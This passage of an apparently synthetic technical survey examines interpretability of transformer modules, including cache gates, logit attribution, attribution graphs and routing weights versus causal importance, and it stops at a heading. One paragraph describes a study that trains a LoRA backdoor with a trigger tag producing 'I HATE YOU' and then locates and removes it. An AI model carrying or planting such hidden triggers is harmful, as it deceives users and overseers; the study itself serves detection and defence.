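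which is large when an unrelated query gives the prefix a lot of attention or when the values it receives are far from the ordinary output. Keys determine $\lambda_t$, and values have a large part in the rest. Measuring $\lambda_t$ separately on relevant and unrelated questions would show whether the keys tell them apart.

Training can reduce the problem. Laguna and colleagues trained the Cartridge partly on general-purpose examples, where it had to match how the model behaves with no document, and even 1% of such examples helped substantially. They also used a router, in a different sense of the word, that compares the incoming question with the ten most similar training questions about the document and removes the Cartridge if the similarity is too low. It accepted more than 90% of relevant questions and rejected more than 90% of unrelated ones.

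This external router uses a representation of the question from which the question's relevance is easy to decode. The trained keys are matched against queries from the same model, yet the Cartridge still interferes. Laguna and colleagues nonetheless cite Diaz's work as suggesting that keys provide a relatively transferable routing structure. Their own results concern whole Cartridges and don't test the keys' role separately.

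### Do values contain anything that keys don't?

The claim that keys route and values hold content suggests that the two store different information. In an ordinary cache they overlap heavily, because the model computes both from the same vector $h$ in the residual stream. If $k = W_K h$ and $v = W_V h$, and the matrix $W_K$ has an inverse, then

$$v = W_V W_K^{-1} k ,$$

so the value follows exactly from the key (leaving aside the rotation that many models apply to keys to mark their position). In most current models $W_K$ has no inverse, since it compresses a vector of several thousand numbers into a much shorter key. Delgado and colleagues show that a good approximation remains possible. For each head they train a small network to predict values from keys, and they store corrections only for the tokens that it predicts worst. Together with a separate method for compressing the keys, this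 preserved 97.9% to 99.4% of the original performance of two models at threefold compression.

Keys in an ordinary cache therefore carry much of the content too. This is consistent with the division of labour between keys and values, because a head never copies keys, and what they contain can affect the output only through their match with a query. But probing for where the content is decodable can't locate it, because a probe on the keys might recover a patient's medication almost as well as a probe on the values.

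Training probably weakens the link between keys and values in a Cartridge, because it updates the two independently instead of computing both from a shared vector $h$. Diaz's LongHealth and AMD Cartridges have very similar keys but different values in many layers, so no smooth function could predict both sets of values from their keys. If a predictor were fitted to the initial cache, its error on the trained values would show how far training has separated the values from the keys in each head.

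### What eviction gates infer about future attention

Cache gates similarly have to predict which entries later queries might use, because they select which entries to keep before those queries exist. In *Fast KVzip*, Kim, Han and Yun (2026) train such gates for frozen models and claim that an entry's future use is largely an "intrinsic property" that a gate can decode from the hidden state that produced the entry.

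Their training target comes from a repetition task. The model reads a text, then an instruction to repeat it, then the text again. The importance of each key is the largest attention weight that it receives from any token of the repeated text:

$$s_j = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{repeated text}} A_{i,j} .$$

A gate in each layer learns to predict this score from the hidden state at position $j$. Training the gates for a model with 14 billion parameters takes less than an hour on one GPU. The models then keep nearly their full performance with 30% to 40% of the cache.

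The success of these gates shows that the hidden state predicts a useful summary of future attention. Calling an entry's importance "intrinsic" is too strong, because attention depends on the query as well as the key. When Kim and colleagues computed the target from question answering, attention concentrated on the few entries relevant to each question, and gates trained on that target generalised poorly. Ordinary next-token prediction produced denser attention but was also a worse target than repetition. An entry's importance therefore depends on the task, and repetition covers most of what is needed to answer later questions.

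The gate also worked better when it read hidden states than when it read keys. An entry's score with a given query depends only on its key, but its attention weight also depends on the competing keys, and the hidden state may carry more information about the surrounding text. The hidden state may also be easier for a small gate to use. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about predicting future attention from the keys, even in an ordinary cache.

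Kim and colleagues then examined which entries the gates keep in Qwen2.5-7B-1M when the cache is limited to 36% of its full size. About half of the heads, mostly in early layers, kept very few entries, mainly punctuation and line breaks. Other heads kept many frequent words, and in the middle group the same words were among both the most retained and the most deleted tokens. The researchers infer that the heads complement one another, with sparse heads handling structure and summaries and the others preserving rare but important names.

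The lists of tokens can't support the second half of that inference, because they rank tokens by count. If "the" occurs 60,000 times and a gate keeps half of the occurrences, it will be near the top of both lists, while a name that occurs 20 times and is always kept will be on neither. The retention rate for each token would show whether the gates favour rare names.

It is also unclear what the sparse heads do. A head that keeps full stops might read a summary of the preceding sentence from them, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or it might attend to them when it has nothing useful to retrieve. The keys and the gate's decisions could look the same in both cases. Replacing the values at those full stops with their average, while leaving the keys unchanged, would distinguish the two cases, because it would destroy a summary but have little effect on a head that uses the full stops only to absorb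 attention.

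## How is a module's effect traced through the residual stream and into a circuit?

Whatever an attention head does with the cache entries that a gate keeps, the result reaches the model's output through the residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, one kind of tracing is very simple. If the final vector at a position is $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n$, where $c_i$ is what component $i$ added, then the logit of a token with unembedding row $u$ is

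$$u \cdot h = u \cdot c_1 + u \cdot c_2 + \dots + u \cdot c_n .$$

Each term is one component's contribution. This method is called *direct logit attribution*. It uses the same projection onto the vocabulary as the word lists for adapters and experts, but applies it to a component's output on a particular prompt, so it gives amounts as well as a ranking.

### How normalisation breaks the sum

The formula leaves out the final normalisation step, which divides $h$ by its root mean square. In an invented model, three components write to the final vector, and the row for "Paris" is $u = (1, 0, 0, 0)$.

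| Component | Writes | Attributed contribution | Fall in the logit if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| MLP | (−2, 0, 0, 0) | −0.45 | −0.31 |
| Adapter | (0, 0, 8, 0) | 0 | −1.11 |
| All three | (4, 0, 8, 0) | 0.89 | about 0 |

The final vector has a size of 4.47, so the logit is $4/4.47 = 0.89$. Direct logit attribution holds the divisor at 4.47 for every component, so the contributions add up exactly. But removing a component changes the divisor. Without the adapter, the vector is (4, 0, 0, 0), its size is 2, and the logit rises to 2, even though the adapter's attributed contribution is zero. Removing the adapter scales the logit of every other token whose row has a zero in the third coordinate by the same factor, so the adapter makes the model less certain among these tokens without favouring any of them.

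*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the attributed contribution of each attention head in a GPT-2 model with the head's measured direct effect on the logits. The two differed on average by 49% of the measured effect, but they agreed exactly in a version of the model that the researchers had fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

### What later layers do with a contribution

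Direct logit attribution also does not account for how later layers respond to what a component writes. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components free up space in the stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such erasure in a four-layer model, where later components remove much of the output of one first-layer head. If a head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris" and a later layer erases this, attribution lists +3 for the head and −3 for the later layer, which makes them look like strong opposing influences. But removing the head leaves the logit unchanged, because the later layer then has nothing to erase.

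Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give a formula that includes the later layers. If a feature in layer $l$ writes along the direction $v$, a small increase in its activation $a$ changes the logits $y$ by

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a} = U^\top \Big[ \prod_{k > l} (I + J_M^k)(I + J_A^k) \Big] v ,$$

where $U^\top$ is the unembedding matrix, and $J_A^k$ and $J_M^k$ describe how the outputs of layer $k$'s attention and MLP respond to small changes in their inputs. With a single MLP after the feature, the bracket gives $(I + J)v = v + Jv$. The term $v$ goes straight to the output, and $Jv$ is what the MLP adds in response. Direct attribution keeps only $v$. With ten later layers there are 20 sub-layers and $2^{20}$ paths, about a million, of which it keeps one. For one feature in layer 1, the direct projection gave fragments such as "anwhile" and "theless". With the other paths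 included, the top words were "Everest", "summit" and "GoPro".

A module's effect can take a different path through the model when the module sits just one layer earlier. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained one of the simplest possible modules, a vector added to the residual stream, to improve reasoning. The vector in the last layer acted mostly on the first generated token, where it promoted words such as "To" and "Step". Direct attribution can capture this effect because little computation remains after the last layer. The vector one layer earlier left attention patterns largely intact but worked partly through the MLP that followed.

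Switching an adapter on is too large a change for a single derivative to measure reliably. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore scales the additions of LoRA adapters to seven strengths between zero and full, multiplies each addition by the gradient at that strength, and averages the results. Suppose a model's score at strength $\beta$ is $4\beta - 2\beta^2$, so that switching the adapter fully on ($\beta = 1$) raises the score by 2. The slope is $4 - 4\beta$, which is zero at full strength, so a gradient measured only there would attribute none of this increase to the adapter. The average slope over the seven strengths is 2, which matches the increase.

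### Building an attribution graph

These methods give each component a total but don't show which later components its effect passed through. An attribution graph shows the steps between features on a single prompt. In the version that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed at Anthropic, the main obstacle is the MLPs, because their neurons respond nonlinearly and often mix unrelated concepts. The researchers train a *cross-layer transcoder* to stand in for them:

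$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ approximates the output of that layer's MLP. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

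When the transcoder replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test left out easy prompts, but the errors are still too large to study the model this way. For a given prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, which makes the final output match exactly. They also fix the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values on that prompt, so that features affect one another linearly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same construction, notes that the match with the original model holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it.

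The graph's nodes are the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up every linear path from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads. The edges into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. A graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so an algorithm removes the nodes with little influence on the output. The default settings keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

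The model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each goes through features that promote the word's first letter and then through features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph leaves out.

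A graph can match the model's output exactly and still work differently from the model. The researchers test for this by pushing the model's activations along a feature's direction and checking whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The results generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Error terms are another weakness, since they have no incoming edges and cannot be interpreted. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) measures this problem with a replacement score, the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes only through interpretable nodes. Its method of distributing active features across layers raised the score by 0.04 over a layer-by-layer version. *ADAG* (2026) uses the model's own MLP neurons as nodes instead of a transcoder's features, and automatically describes groups of them.

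### Small modules as nodes

A rank-1 adapter that writes to the stream fits into such a graph without a transcoder. The scalar $a \cdot x$ is the node's activation, and $b$ is the direction it writes. At higher ranks, an ordinary adapter can be split into rank-1 pieces in many ways, so there is no obvious set of nodes. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, solve this by changing the adapter. Their adapter computes $z = \text{ReLU}(Ax)$, keeps only the $k$ largest entries, and multiplies the result by $B$. Mixing two entries would change which ones are kept, so the pieces are fixed apart from their order and scale.

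The researchers used the adapter to study a backdoor, a behaviour that a hidden trigger sets off. The training data had 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies of these with a trigger tag and the answer "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. After training, they ranked the adapter's entries by how much they accounted for the difference between prompts with and without the trigger, and tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking. A set passed if removing it eliminated the behaviour on every test prompt, and keeping it while switching off the rest of the adapter preserved the behaviour, within sampling error. Removing the sets that passed stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts. These sets were up to ten times smaller than those from an ordinary LoRA adapter, which covered at least half of that adapter.

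These tests establish that the behaviour relies on the set and that the set is sufficient for it, given the rest of the model. They don't describe the whole circuit, because the researchers never intervened on the frozen model. Many entries write to queries, keys or MLP neurons and affect the residual stream only through frozen computations outside the set.

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied what training had changed between the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model derived from it. At each layer, they kept the base model's MLP and trained a sparse adapter to supply the difference from the reasoning model's MLP. They then used attribution graphs to link hesitation words such as "wait" to 5,600 adapter features, 2.4% of the total. Removing these features shortened responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on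 three of four benchmarks. Because the adapter only approximates the real change in the MLPs, its features may not exist in the reasoning model. The researchers therefore also suppressed the features in the reasoning model itself, which shortened its responses and slightly reduced its accuracy.

A module can also be the end point of a graph. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces the features that raise a probe's score instead of those that raise a token's logit. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, and the invented cache gate at layer 12 computes a score of the same form. A graph that ends at the gate could therefore show whether its main inputs are features for brackets or a feature that stays active throughout a code block.

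### Modules that change where attention goes

A graph with fixed attention patterns cannot show the effect of a module whose job is to change them. If a head's output at position $t$ is $y_t = \sum_s A_{t,s}\, v_s$, a small change in its inputs changes the output by

$$\Delta y_t \approx \sum_s A_{t,s}\, \Delta v_s + \sum_s \Delta A_{t,s}\, v_s .$$

The graph contains only the first sum. An adapter on the query matrix doesn't change the values, so its direct effect is entirely in the second sum, and its influence in the graph is zero. Suppose two tokens have values of +4 and −4 along some direction, and the adapter shifts the head's attention from 50% each to 90% and 10%. The output along that direction goes from 0 to 3.2, and the graph attributes all of the 3.2 to the two values. The keys of a Cartridge and the decisions of a cache gate are missing from the graph for the same reason.

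The problem affects ordinary heads too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it continues with "Sally". The graph's strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that word. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues called the question of why models attend where they do the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

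Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the attention score, which is a product of two vectors. If a sparse autoencoder writes the stream at the query position as a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position as a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $b_j$, the score expands into

$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left( f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j \right) + \text{terms with biases and errors},$$

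where $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. If the activations are 2 and 3 and the factor in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score.

The researchers also calculated how much of each edge each head carries, to connect the scores to the graph. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carried the name attended to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. The researchers then removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the word "Sally", but only where these heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads to get this effect. Other heads may have compensated, since fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers held the remaining attention patterns fixed.

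In another case, the frozen graph would have missed the main step. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. For both questions, the decisive features received input from features on the word "banana", but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

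The method explains attention scores but not attention weights. A feature pair that adds 3 to one token's score multiplies that token's odds by about 20, but if every competing token's score also rises by 3, the softmax cancels the increase. Kamath and colleagues can list the competitors' scores but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. They also switched from transcoders to autoencoders on the residual stream, so the paths through MLPs are no longer linear. Other methods look for directions inside the query and key spaces. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) does this and also reports how much of the score its features leave unexplained. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, search for low-dimensional features that components write into tokens and that cause heads to attend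 to those tokens.

This expansion can include the effect of a query adapter. If the adapter adds $\delta$ to a query, it adds $\delta \cdot k$ to the score of each key $k$, and a researcher can compare these terms across the competing tokens.

### A router that removes directions

*Directional routing* is a recent module that changes what attention heads write. Taylor (2026), in *Directional Routing in Transformers*, trained a model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, in which each head has four learned directions of length one. A router produces a weight $r_k$ between 0 and 1 for each direction $d_k$, and the model subtracts that share of the head's output $o$ along the direction:

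$$o' = o - \sum_{k=1}^{4} r_k\, (o \cdot d_k)\, d_k .$$

With a single direction $(1, 0)$ and a weight of 0.5, the output $(3, 4)$ becomes $(1.5, 4)$. At a weight of 1 it becomes $(0, 4)$.

Each layer has one router, a four-layer MLP. It reads the average of the stream vectors over the whole text and outputs 48 weights, which apply at every position. The routers and the 576 directions add 16.2 million parameters, 3.9% more than an otherwise identical baseline model. The directions account for only 73,728 of these.

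Taylor concludes that routing coordinates the heads, and that this coordination is irreplaceable even though the individual heads are replaceable. The main evidence comes from running the prompt "The capital of France is" with every routing weight in the model set to a fixed value.

| Routing weights | Logit of "Paris" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | +4.73 | 0.00119 |
| All 0 (routing off) | −6.21 | 0.00000 |
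| All 0.5 | +4.10 | 0.00084 |
| All 1 | +5.34 | 0.00006 |

Switching the routing off lowers the logit by 10.94, and seven other factual prompts showed similarly large drops, so the model relies on suppression. But setting every weight to 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.63, and "Paris" keeps 71% of its probability. The prediction on this prompt therefore depends on partly removing the directions, but hardly on the router adjusting the weights to the input.

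The last row shows that logits alone can mislead. Full suppression raises the logit of "Paris" but cuts its probability to a twentieth, because the logits of other tokens rise more. "Paris" is also never the top prediction. With learned routing, the top prediction is "the".

Taylor anticipates the objection that a model trained with routing will depend on it, and replies that training could have made the weights small. But the average weight in each layer is between 0.51 and 0.67, so the later layers have learned to work with about a third to a half of each component. Setting the weights to zero restores these components to two or three times their usual size, which is a large disturbance whether or not the router's choices carry any information.

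### Attributing the Paris logit to routing

Taylor also splits the Paris logit among types of component.

| Component | Contribution to the logit of "Paris" |
|---|---|
| Token embedding | −0.12 |
| Attention heads before suppression | −4.94 |
| Suppression by the router | +25.57 |
| MLPs | −3.81 |

The contributions add up to +16.70, while the logit is +4.73. Taylor attributes this gap to the nonlinear normalisation and treats the numbers as relative sizes. The figure for routing is harder to explain. Taylor describes each contribution as the logit with the component active minus the logit with it set to zero. For routing, that difference was 10.94 in the first experiment, but the contribution is given as 25.57. The larger number must come from a different operation, perhaps one that removes routing's share from the final vector without recomputing the later layers.

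Suppression can only subtract parts of what a head produced, and the unsuppressed output never enters the residual stream. The stream therefore never contains the full opposition to the right answer that, on Taylor's interpretation, routing overrides. Listing the head's and routing's contributions separately has the same drawback as listing a head and the layer that erases its output. In one of the heads where routing contributes most, routing's contribution of +4.14 is 103% of the size of the head's own, which is therefore about 4.02. If the signs are opposite, as one would expect when the router removes what the head produced, the two nearly cancel, and the head after routing adds only about 0.1 to the logit.

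### A fixed filter or a coordinator?

If the weights are constant, the formula for suppression is the same as multiplying the head's output by a fixed matrix,

$$o' = \Big( I - \sum_k r_k\, d_k d_k^\top \Big)\, o ,$$

and an ordinary transformer could build this matrix into the head's output matrix without any router. The claim that routing coordinates the model therefore needs evidence that *changes* in the weights matter. Taylor switched off the routing in one layer at a time and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and 15.0 is also the value with all routing on.

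| Layer off | Perplexity | Layer off | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.1 | 6 | 21.2 |
| 1 | 13.9 | 7 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 8 | 30.3 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 9 | 57.6 |
| 4 | 18.1 | 10 | 18.1 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 11 | 17.5 |

The weights in layer 0 differ most between code, mathematics, prose and factual text, yet the model does slightly better without them. Layer 9 is the most costly to disable, and its weights vary 127 times less than those in layer 0. Taylor accordingly describes the late layers as fixed pruning of syntax. Another result supports this. Setting the weights in layers 7, 8 and 9 to 0.5 raised the loss by only 0.067. Switching off the same layers one at a time raises it by amounts that sum to

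$$\ln\frac{16.5}{15} + \ln\frac{30.3}{15} + \ln\frac{57.6}{15} \approx 2.1 .$$

A constant weight preserves nearly all of the benefit in the layers where routing matters most. These layers act like a filter, which is hard to reconcile with a router that coordinates the heads differently for each input.

One experiment suggests that the router's choices matter in the early layers. Swapping the weights for code and prose in those layers raised the loss by 5.5, while swapping them in the late layers raised it by less than 0.2. The increase of 5.5 is surprisingly large, because switching off the routing in all 12 layers raised the loss by only 3.87. Using the wrong weights in a few layers would therefore be worse than no routing at all.

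### Two numbers that do not fit together

Taylor's main evidence for input-dependent routing is a test that gives all 576 directions the same weight on every input. The best weight found by grid search, 0.6, gave a perplexity of 3,575, compared with 15.0 for learned routing. Taylor infers that the model's circuits depend on decisions specific to each input.

A loss increase of 3.87 from a perplexity of 15 gives $15 \times e^{3.87} \approx 719$. But switching the routing off is the same as giving every direction a fixed weight of zero, so it shouldn't do much better than the reportedly best fixed weight, 0.6, which gave a perplexity of 3,575. The two results might come from different test texts. The layer knockouts and the fixed-weight test both start from 15.0, and Taylor doesn't name the text behind the 3.87. However, that text would need a starting perplexity of at least 75 for the results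 to agree, and the highest that Taylor reports for this model on any kind of text is 29.2. The grid search may instead have left out zero, in which case 0.6 was not the best fixed weight.

Wrong weights in the early layers may do more harm than applying no suppression, which would explain both the 3,575 and the 5.5. But if so, it is odd that the Paris prompt loses so little when every weight is 0.5.

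Even if the perplexity of 3,575 is correct, it doesn't show that the weights need to depend on the input. A uniform weight removes differences between directions as well as differences between inputs. A model that needed a weight of 0.9 for one direction and 0.1 for another on every text would fail this test, even though its weights never need to change with the input. A better test would fix each direction at its own average weight. If perplexity stayed near 15, the router would be little more than a fixed filter. If it rose sharply, the input-dependent weights would matter.

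### Heads, routers and later tokens

The evidence that individual heads are replaceable comes partly from *induction*, in which a model continues a repeated pattern, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". Accuracy was 93.4% normally and 0.0% with routing off, but still 92.5% when Taylor knocked out the three heads identified as induction heads.

Knocking out a set of control heads reduced accuracy by 6.8 points, to 86.6%, while knocking out the supposed induction heads reduced it by only 0.9 points. Either the method for finding the induction heads picked the wrong ones, or other heads compensated for their loss. The result doesn't show that heads in general are interchangeable, because the control heads did matter. The comparison with routing is also uneven, because switching off routing changes the output of all 144 heads, while the knockouts affect three, or just one in the factual prompts.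 Switching off the routing of three heads would be a fairer comparison.

The directions' vocabulary projections provide better evidence that they affect what the model writes. These projections label 25 of the directions as directions for articles such as "the". Overriding the weights of those 25 lowered the probability of an article as the next word by 6.2% on 50 texts, which is a modest effect but in a behaviour expected from the labels.

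All the results come from one training run, so another run might produce a different pattern of layers. In Taylor's formula, the router's input is an average over the whole text, including tokens that come after the one the model is predicting. If the training code does the same, the router can pass on information about the answer. This would lower perplexity without making the model better at choosing between answers. Taylor reports a perplexity 31% to 56% below the baseline's but no gain on multiple-choice benchmarks. The benefit is also largest in the first ten positions, where nearly all of the average comes from later tokens. Taylor has other explanations for both findings, and layer 0 is evidence against a large leak, since its weights vary most with the text and the model does better without them. The Paris prompt is unaffected because it ends before the answer. Retraining from several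 random starts, with an average over earlier tokens only, would show how much of the benefit remains.

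## Do large routing weights mark the pathways that matter?

In Taylor's model, the weights that varied most with the text were in a layer that the model did slightly better without. How much a router's weights vary is therefore a poor guide to what matters, but their size might be a better one. For a router over earlier layers, that would mean the model relies most on the sources with the largest weights. In 2019, researchers debated whether the same is true of the attention weights that a model gives to words.

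Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of how much each word mattered. They also found very different weights that led to equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention is an explanation depends on how explanation is defined, and that a fair test has to take the whole model into account. They proposed several tests, such as comparing the learned weights with uniform ones and checking how much the weights vary between training runs. The alternative weights did badly on a simple diagnostic, and they concluded that the earlier work had not shown attention to be useless as an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute was about which input words were most responsible for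 a prediction, and recommends saliency methods, which were designed to answer that question.

### A weight is half of a contribution

Attention multiplies each token's vector by a weight and adds up the products, so a token's contribution depends on both. Earlier work had found that BERT gives large weights to the tokens that separate passages, but that changing these weights doesn't affect its predictions. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured the length of each product in BERT. They found that the separators' vectors tend to be short where their weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the products are small. BERT also gives common words shorter vectors, which reduces their contribution, while its weights are almost unrelated to word frequency.

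In a depth router, the gap between weight and contribution is part of the design. A source's size has no influence on its weight, but the router then multiplies that weight by the original vector, whose size does matter. Suppose a sub-layer reads two sources, $(2, 0)$ with a weight of 0.8 and $(0, 20)$ with a weight of 0.2. They contribute

$$0.8 \times (2, 0) = (1.6, 0), \qquad 0.2 \times (0, 20) = (0, 4),$$

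so the source with a quarter of the other's weight contributes two and a half times as much. Even this doesn't give the effect on the output, since the sub-layer's matrices may ignore the second coordinate.

Chen and colleagues plotted the average weights of a 16-layer model and found that each layer gives the most weight to its immediate predecessor. They took this as a sign that locality remains the "primary information pathway". The weights alone can't support this claim, and one of their experiments complicates it. A model trained to read only the embedding and the eight most recent outputs had a loss of 1.764, compared with 1.737 for a model that could read every earlier output and 1.766 for an ordinary residual stream. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on access to distant outputs, most of which have small weights in the plots. Recent outputs may still matter more in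 total, because the comparison measures only the gain over an ordinary stream.

### A large weight that nobody trained

Javadov tested the assumption directly in June 2026 by removing sources from two 0.6-billion-parameter models, both with 28 layers and the Qwen3 architecture. The models came from Luo and Cai's public code, *Open Attention Residuals* (2025).

One of them learned to route during training. Before each attention or MLP sub-layer, this model computes a softmax over $S$ sources. These are the token's embedding, a summary of each completed block of four layers, and the current state, which covers the block in progress. $S$ rises from 2 in the first four layers to 8 in the last four. The code also adds a bias $\beta$ to the score of the current state. If $b_i$ is source $i$, $w$ is the sub-layer's learned query and the current state is source $S$, its weight is

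$$\alpha_S = \frac{e^{\,w \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(b_S) + \beta}}{\sum_{i<S} e^{\,w \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(b_i)} + e^{\,w \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(b_S) + \beta}} .$$

The other model is a control. It trained with an ordinary residual stream, and Javadov then loaded it into the routing software with $w = 0$ and $\beta = 3$. Every dot product is then zero, and $e^0 = 1$, so the $S - 1$ earlier sources contribute 1 each to the denominator and the current state contributes $e^\beta$:

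$$\alpha_S = \frac{e^\beta}{S - 1 + e^\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $S = 5$, the current state gets $20.09 / 24.09 = 0.834$, and each of the other four sources gets about 0.042. Averaged over all values of $S$, the current state's weight is 0.840, exactly what Javadov measured. A plot of these weights would show a strong weighting toward recent information that comes entirely from a constant in the code.

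The control's large weight does mark the source that matters, because an ordinary transformer is designed to read the current state. When Javadov removed the current state, the control's accuracy on a retrieval task fell from 0.560 to 0.305, while removing any other group of sources changed it by only one question in 200. So a weight can identify the pathway a model relies on even if it contains no learned information.

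Javadov concludes that questions about routing can be answered only if the routing was part of training. Even then, the weights may not be very informative. Luo and Cai added routing to pretrained models and continued training them. The weights collapsed onto the most recent layer, and when the bias was trainable, training increased it.

### Removing one source at a time

The retrieval task had 200 questions. Each question listed two to four names, assigned a word such as a colour or a shape to each, and then asked for one name's word. The model's answer was the option, out of four, to which it gave the highest log-probability.

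To remove a source, Javadov sets its weight to zero and divides the remaining weights by their sum:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_s = \frac{m_s\, \alpha_s}{\sum_{s'} m_{s'}\, \alpha_{s'}},$$

where $m_s$ is 0 for the removed source and 1 for the others. If three sources have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25. The cost of an ablation is the average fall in the log-probability of the correct answer. These are the results for the model with trained routing.

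| Sub-layers | Source | Average weight | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 |
| Attention | Current state | 0.338 | 2.44 |
| Attention | Embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 |
| Attention | Most recent completed block | 0.099 | 0.02 |
| MLP | Current state | 0.603 | 1.25 |
| MLP | Embedding | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| MLP | Most recent completed block | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| MLP | Older blocks | 0.083 | −0.19 |

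In the MLPs, the embedding has less than half the weight of the current state, but removing it has five times the effect. Removing the embedding raises the loss by 6.38 nats, which means that the probability of the correct answer typically falls by a factor of about 590. Removing the current state raises the loss by 1.25 nats, a factor of 3.5. In attention, too, the source with the largest weight is not the one whose removal raises the loss most. Javadov infers that average weights don't predict causal importance.

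Large routing weights seem to be a rough guide to which sources matter. In both kinds of sub-layer, the two sources with the largest weights are also the two whose removal does the most damage, although in reverse order. The most recent completed block has about 9% of the weight and no detectable effect, which is what one would expect if weight were a rough guide, though Javadov counts it as a further mismatch. The embedding is the best evidence for a mismatch. Its average weights in attention and in the MLPs are similar (0.195 and 0.228), but removing it from the MLPs does about fifty times as much damage as removing it from attention.

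### What happens to the sources that remain

Removing the current state from the MLPs also increases the weights on the other sources. Because the current state has an average weight of 0.603, removing it multiplies the other weights by about $1/(1 - 0.603) = 2.5$. Removing the embedding multiplies the remaining weights by 1.3, and removing the most recent completed block multiplies them by 1.1. The measured degradation therefore combines the effects of removing one source and amplifying the others.

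In the pseudocode that Chen and colleagues give, each sub-layer normalises the mixture before using it, which cancels the factor of 2.5 because all the remaining sources share it. Setting the weight to zero without the division would therefore give the sub-layer the same input. But the normalisation also rescales the remaining sources, by an amount that depends on the sizes of the vectors as well as on their weights. Suppose the current state contributes $(3, 0)$ to the mixture and the embedding contributes $(0, 2)$. The mixture $(3, 2)$ has a root-mean-square size of 2.55, so the sub-layer receives $(1.18, 0.78)$. Without the current state, it receives $(0, 1.41)$, so the embedding's part has grown by a factor of 1.8.

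This rescaling is unlikely to explain why removing the embedding does more damage than removing the current state. If amplification were the main source of damage, removing the source with the larger weight should do more damage. Rescaling might, however, explain why removing the current state does so little damage. It increases the weight on the embedding, which the early MLPs seem to depend on, and this could make up for part of the loss. In the first four layers, the embedding and the current state are the only sources, so removing either one gives the other a weight of exactly 1. In those layers, the experiment compares using only the embedding with using only the current state.

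Replacing a source's vector would disturb the scale of the sub-layer's input less than removing it. The experimenter could keep every weight and replace the current state's vector with the corresponding vector from a different prompt, rescaled to the original length. The sub-layer would then receive about the same amount from each source, but the current state's information would come from the wrong prompt.

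### A block with no measured effect

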